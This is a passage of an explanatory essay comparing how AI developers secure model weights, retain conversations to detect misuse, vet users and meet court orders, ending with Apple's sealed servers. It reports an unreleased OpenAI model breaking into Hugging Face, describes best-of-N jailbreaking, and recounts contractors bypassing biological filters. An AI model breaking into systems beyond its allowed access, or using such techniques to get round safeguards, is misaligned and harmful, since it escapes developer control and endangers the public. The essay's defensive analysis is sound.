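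Google also takes its levels from RAND. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, now sets "Security Level 2+" as the standard for misuse risks. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, this adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups to RAND's SL2. The misuse standard does not cover attacks by leading state agencies, which puts Google close to Anthropic's position in 2025. The 2025 version of the framework reserved its highest protection, Security Level 4, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. The analysis of the 2026 version criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

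OpenAI has been less specific. Its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to a model's abilities. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model at the "High" level before release, and those of a model at the "Critical" level both during development and before release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, said the framework should discuss which attackers OpenAI planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic had done. Without such a list, outsiders can't tell whether a successful theft by a foreign state would be a broken promise or a risk the company had accepted.

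Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. One reason was that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, which it did. The other was that an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A developer therefore has to count its own models among the threats it plans for. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepts that testing models internally has become riskier, and the company has since added stricter isolation and encryption of unfinished versions of its models. None of RAND's five attackers quite fits this case, since the model is already inside the developer's systems.

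### Why detection needs old conversations

Customers can use a model for harm even if its developer protects the weights perfectly. Most filters judge one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of 300 gets through is 78%.

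Attackers are much easier to detect when a developer looks at many requests together. Suppose a filter flags 2% of an honest customer's requests and 10% of an attacker's as mildly suspicious. Blocking every flagged request would annoy the honest customer and still let through 90% of the attacker's requests. But over 300 requests, the honest customer would collect about six flags and the attacker about 30. A rule that investigates anyone with 20 or more flags would catch about 98% of such attackers and fewer than one honest customer in 100,000.

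A provider could apply that rule by storing only the number of warnings. But it needs the text of the requests to notice that 300 of them are versions of one question, or to search last week's traffic for a trick it discovered today. Attackers can also spread their work over many accounts so that each gets few warnings. An attack spread over several months might escape any search limited to the last 30 days.

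Anthropic reports that it banned 832 accounts for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them with automated safeguards and human investigators. The bans show that monitoring catches people, but not how many bans depended on stored conversations or how many attackers went unnoticed.

### The present terms

Business customers often ask for zero data retention, meaning that the provider keeps neither their requests nor the answers. The bank has good reason to ask for it, because if its assistant drafts 400 messages a day and the provider keeps each request for 30 days, the provider will hold about 12,000 requests at any time, many containing a customer's file.

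Until June 2026, eligible businesses could use any Claude model with zero data retention. Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30 days' retention for both. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* noted that the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, Anthropic wrote in an August risk report that the policy "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and it expected real risks to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. Anthropic kept the rule because it considered retention essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

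The terms are therefore stricter for the strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models under the rule, which have included Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 since 9 November 2026. Older models keep their existing terms. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled process, for example after an automated warning, and each access is recorded in a log they can't alter.

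Competitors did not follow. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems search related requests for patterns while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement, designed with more than 100 customers, many of them banks and other regulated companies. Until Anthropic's arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business.

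| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who gets the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for its strongest models | with Anthropic or its cloud partner, at least 30 days | Anthropic, whose approved reviewers may read the text |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | in the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses | the customer |
| OpenAI's default for developers | with OpenAI, normally up to 30 days | OpenAI |
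| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | in storage that the customer controls | the customer in full; OpenAI only the type and severity |

The two private arrangements differ in who can act on a warning. Anthropic's sends warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. This works when someone steals a customer's login details, which Anthropic gives as a reason for monitoring, because the customer is the victim and wants to know. But if the customer is a front for a criminal group, the criminals receive the warnings, and Anthropic has to rely on its eligibility checks and on the filters that still examine each request as it arrives.

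OpenAI can use the type and severity of the warning to decide whether to act against a customer. But it can't see the text, so it can't check whether a drug company's chemists have set off a false alarm unless the company chooses to share its records.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It may then keep their text in encrypted storage that people review only if the law requires it. It may instead keep text that its filters have flagged and let staff read it, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. Both companies can therefore see more when the danger is greater. Anthropic applies its rule to everyone who uses a strong model, with exceptions for customers it trusts, while OpenAI gives approved customers privacy from the start but can withdraw it. Anthropic's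 approach is better at finding attackers nobody suspects yet, but it exposes more innocent customers.

### Checking the user instead of the request

A filter can't always distinguish a defender from an attacker, because both might make the same request, such as when a bank's security team and a thief each ask a model to find flaws in the bank's login page. Anthropic deals with this by selling one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on hacking and biology. Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards and is open only to approved partners.

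When the first pair came out in June, Forrester reported that Fable 5 could block questions about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, and that by Anthropic's figures this happened in under 5% of sessions. Most customers lose little from this, but the loss is much larger for a security firm or a biology laboratory, which may ask such questions all day. These customers have a reason to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic then has to check who they are, where they work and how well they protect their accounts. SC Media reported that OpenAI has planned a comparable programme, with tiers of access for trusted users.

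Such checks use information from outside the request, such as an employer or research record, which is hard to fake with clever wording. But vetting one person provides little information about others who later use the account. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers exploited a flaw to get a key to its models and used them outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that access included Mythos Preview without the filters that block biological questions. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors took no model weights and did not reach customer data.

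The case gives some support to Anthropic's view that use without safeguards is more likely than theft of the weights. It also shows that people with legitimate access can bypass the safeguards, and that the company's own monitoring did not find these people first.

Approved users give up more privacy in return for fewer filters. Anthropic's temporary offer of zero retention applies only to the Fable models, so Mythos users must still accept 30 days of data storage. This is sensible, because when a developer removes filters for someone, records of that person's use become the main remaining protection. A hospital that wants Mythos for research on dangerous viruses might still find these terms hard to reconcile with its duties to patients, and would do better to keep patient records out of those requests.

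### A court order to keep everything

Both companies' retention terms allow longer storage if the law requires it, and OpenAI has already had to do this on a very large scale. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that users' conversations might contain copies of its articles. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output records that it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might have required it to delete.

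OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. It objected that the court order to keep them broke its promises to users, but lost. The order covered all consumer accounts, free and paid, and the ordinary service for developers. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved. In November the same judge ordered it to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

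Neither side in the lawsuit was an attacker, so a threat model that lists only thieves would have missed this risk. The judge did not need to weigh the privacy of ChatGPT's users as OpenAI had done when it chose the 30-day limit. Customers with zero retention were unaffected, since OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. The bank should therefore read "deleted after 30 days" as the provider's intention, and send nothing under those terms that it couldn't accept being kept for years.

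A court could still reach the text if the bank kept it in its own cloud account, because a judge can order the bank to preserve its records. But the bank would know about the order and could argue against it.

### Apple's sealed servers

Apple went further than zero retention. In June 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. Under an ordinary zero-retention agreement, a customer trusts the provider not to keep what it receives. Apple designed its servers so that its own staff should be unable to read a request in the first place:

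1. The phone encrypts the request so that only certain servers can open it. It accepts only servers whose software appears in a public log, which outside researchers can inspect.
2. A relay run by another company hides the phone's network address from Apple. A single-use credential proves that the request comes from a genuine user without showing which one.
3. The server answers, then deletes the request. It has no general-purpose logging, and no remote login through which an administrator could look inside.

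Google's newer keyboard system also combines sealed hardware with a public log, but uses them to train a model on stored examples. Apple's servers keep nothing after answering a request, so Apple would have no requests to hand over if a court ordered it to.

The same design prevents most of the detection that Anthropic and OpenAI consider necessary. Apple can filter a request inside the server while handling it, and it could limit how many credentials a device gets. But it can't see that 300 requests are variations on one question, or even that they come from one person. It can't search old requests after someone discovers a new trick, and it has no text to show an investigator who suspects a user of planning an attack.

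Not keeping requests carried little risk for Apple at launch, because the service mostly rewrote messages and summarised text, and someone who fooled it gained almost nothing. The risk would be far greater for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software. Apple would also find it hard to start keeping requests secretly, because it would have to put new software on the servers, and phones would not use them until that software appeared in the public log.
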